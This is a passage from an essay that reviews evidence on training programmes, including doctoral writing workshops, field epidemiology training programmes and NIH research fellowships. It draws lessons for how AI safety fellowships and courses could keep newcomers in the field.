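A randomised trial gives some support to courses that meet repeatedly. In *Doctoral writing workshops*, Sarnecka, Silva and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 32 doctoral students to start a workshop either immediately or five weeks later. Participants met twice a week for nearly three hours. They wrote in silence together, set goals, discussed their progress and commented on one another's drafts.

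The workshop made students enjoy writing more, plan their research further ahead and feel able to work in shorter blocks of time. The improvements lasted at least another five weeks, during which the first group could attend meetings led by other students. The researchers randomly chose which students started first, so the workshop is the likely cause of the early differences. But most of the results come from surveys of people who knew which group they were in, and ten weeks is too short to show whether anyone finished a thesis sooner. The researchers invited more than 1,000 students and enrolled 35, so the results apply to people who badly wanted help.

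*The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that the courses help for up to about six months, with uncertain effects after that. This may be enough for a new surgeon who will soon have to handle an emergency. But a newcomer to AI safety may wait longer than six months for a fellowship, and could by then have forgotten much of what a course taught.

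*How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact the Development of Professional Research Skills* (2026) compares a two-year research programme with a one-year version. The two-year students rated their research skills more highly and had more publications and presentations, but they were no more likely to go on to graduate school. Some of the extra publications are unsurprising, since the students had twice as long to produce them. If the main goal is to keep people in research, a one-year programme might do just as well.

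H3ABioNet, a network for bioinformatics in Africa, offered repeated contact where expert teachers are scarce. Lecturers recorded talks for its introductory course, and groups in several countries downloaded them to watch together in local classrooms, so they didn't need a reliable internet connection during the lesson. Teaching assistants helped in the room, and the lecturers answered questions by video and in online forums. TARA's Saturday courses divide the teaching in much the same way.

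This arrangement lets one lecturer teach many classrooms and gives learners people nearby to study with, but not a research supervisor or a job. An AI safety organiser who copies it should measure completion separately for each classroom, because an average could hide a city where nearly everyone dropped out.

### Training people to investigate outbreaks

Field epidemiology training offers supervision and, in many countries, a job. Field epidemiologists find the source of disease outbreaks and advise on how to stop them. *Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh* traces the model to a programme that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) founded in 1951. The CDC began supporting similar programmes abroad in 1980. Most trainees work for health ministries or public health institutes. They spend a quarter of the programme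 in lessons and the rest applying what they learn at work, with a mentor. There are basic, intermediate and advanced levels, and an advanced programme can take two years.

Field epidemiology training programmes outside the United States produced 3,678 graduates between 1997 and August 2012, according to *An evaluation of the global network of field epidemiology and laboratory training programmes*. This was about 73 per cent of everyone who had enrolled, which implies that about 1,360 people had not graduated. Most of them had probably not dropped out, since 1,269 people were in training at the time. *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs*, a 2025 review, counts 98 programmes and more than 20,000 graduates.

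Reports from single countries give more detail. The figures in the table come from *Public health systems strengthening in Africa* (South Africa), *Needs assessment of the advanced Ghana field epidemiology and laboratory training program*, *Building epidemiological capacity to strengthen health systems* (Papua New Guinea), and *Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada*.

| Programme | Who finished | What they did afterwards |
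|---|---|---|
| South Africa, first three cohorts | 30 finished the training, 19 of them with a degree by 2011 | 24 of the 30 worked in public health in South Africa |
| Ghana, advanced, 2007–2024 | 192 of 201 | 16 were studying for a doctorate and 8 had completed one |
| Papua New Guinea, advanced, from 2019 | 17 of 30, during the COVID-19 pandemic | 14 of the 17 used surveillance data to plan health programmes |
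| Canada, 2018–2023 | Not given; 24 graduates (69 per cent) answered a survey | 16 (84 per cent of those who answered the question) still worked on disease surveillance |

Ghana's programme also trains people from Liberia, Sierra Leone, The Gambia and other countries. A region with too few mentors to run a programme in every country can start with one shared programme.

Most graduates appear to stay in public health. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80 per cent of recent graduates still work for their health ministry or its equivalent, and that in many countries the figure is close to 100 per cent. Some governments created posts for them, such as provincial epidemiologist, or made the training a requirement for existing jobs. Graduates usually run the national programmes and supervise the next trainees, and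 some have gone abroad to help set up new programmes. The training therefore adds to the supply of mentors, which is very hard to do in AI safety fellowships.

MATS also claims that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in its field, but the two figures mean different things because many field epidemiologists already worked for the ministry before they trained. Their continued employment shows that they stayed in the field, not that the programme recruited them. Similarly, ARENA cannot take credit for jobs that its participants had accepted before the course.

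*Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program* recommends better pay and working conditions to keep graduates. In *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010) looked at alumni records because most evidence that graduates stayed in their home countries was anecdotal.

In *Building public health capacity* (2026), 49 graduates of Papua New Guinea's intermediate programme report investigating 588 outbreaks. Some graduates may have counted the same outbreak, and many of the outbreaks might have been investigated without the training. The 2025 review found only 16 published evaluations, most of them descriptive. *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme* (Brinkwirth, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Germany's programme using programme records, a survey of graduates and a workshop for health officials, but none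 of these methods shows what similar people would have done without the programme.

Governments had other reasons to hire epidemiologists during these years, including SARS in 2003 and the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014. The profession would probably have grown somewhat anyway, although the ministries would have had fewer trained people to choose from.

### Fellowships that may have changed careers

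A research programme for young doctors at the US National Institutes of Health provides better evidence. During the Vietnam War, a place there counted as military service, which attracted many doctors who might otherwise never have tried research. Economists later traced 3,075 medical graduates who had applied between 1965 and 1975, and compared those who attended with those who passed the first screening but did not get in.

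The doctors who attended were twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterwards, and considerably less likely to move into purely clinical work later. The economists matched the two groups on what they could observe, but selection could still explain some of the difference. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a count of successful alumni.

From 1994, the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, ran two-week summer institutes in behavioural economics, the study of how people really make economic decisions, including their predictable mistakes. The institutes brought doctoral students and young academics together with leading researchers such as Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler. Several participants later became prominent in the field, but successful alumni can be misleading evidence of what a course achieved.

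However, these people were talented and had chosen the subject before they arrived, and behavioural economics was becoming much more popular. Kahneman shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and departments that had once ignored the subject began to hire its researchers, so anyone who joined the field early had a good chance of doing well. The institutes may still have helped, since two weeks is long enough to introduce isolated students to future colleagues. But those students already had supervisors and research projects to return to, and most newcomers to AI safety have neither.

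### Supervised work, repeated contact and a job to go to

Field epidemiology programmes combine three things that most boot camps lack: real work under supervision, contact over many months and an employer who wants the graduates. These features may be why graduates stay, but the programmes also select experienced professionals and often train people who already have a job, which could also explain it. Because the three features usually occur together, the record cannot show which matters most or whether any would work alone.

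Repeated contact has the strongest support, from the writing trial and from research on spacing lessons. Nobody has tested the other two in this way, but they are likely to help, because people forget skills they do not use and a mentor can correct mistakes that a beginner would not notice. A job lined up after the course solves both problems if it comes with supervision.

AI safety organisers could test whether repeated contact helps without redesigning their courses. After a five-week course, they could randomly choose half of the graduates who want to continue and give them a project meeting every fortnight for six months. A year later, they could compare how many people in each half had finished a piece of research or found relevant work. The test would need several courses to give a clear answer.

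Finding employers is harder, because AI safety has no equivalent of a health ministry in every country. Organisers could start with institutions that already need people to test AI systems, such as regulators, hospitals and banks. If the bank in Medellín had wanted someone to check its chatbots, it could have kept paying Lucía, the invented software tester, while she trained part time on its systems with an outside mentor. She might have done less ambitious research than in a fellowship, but she would not have had to study during her holidays or wonder whether a job would follow.
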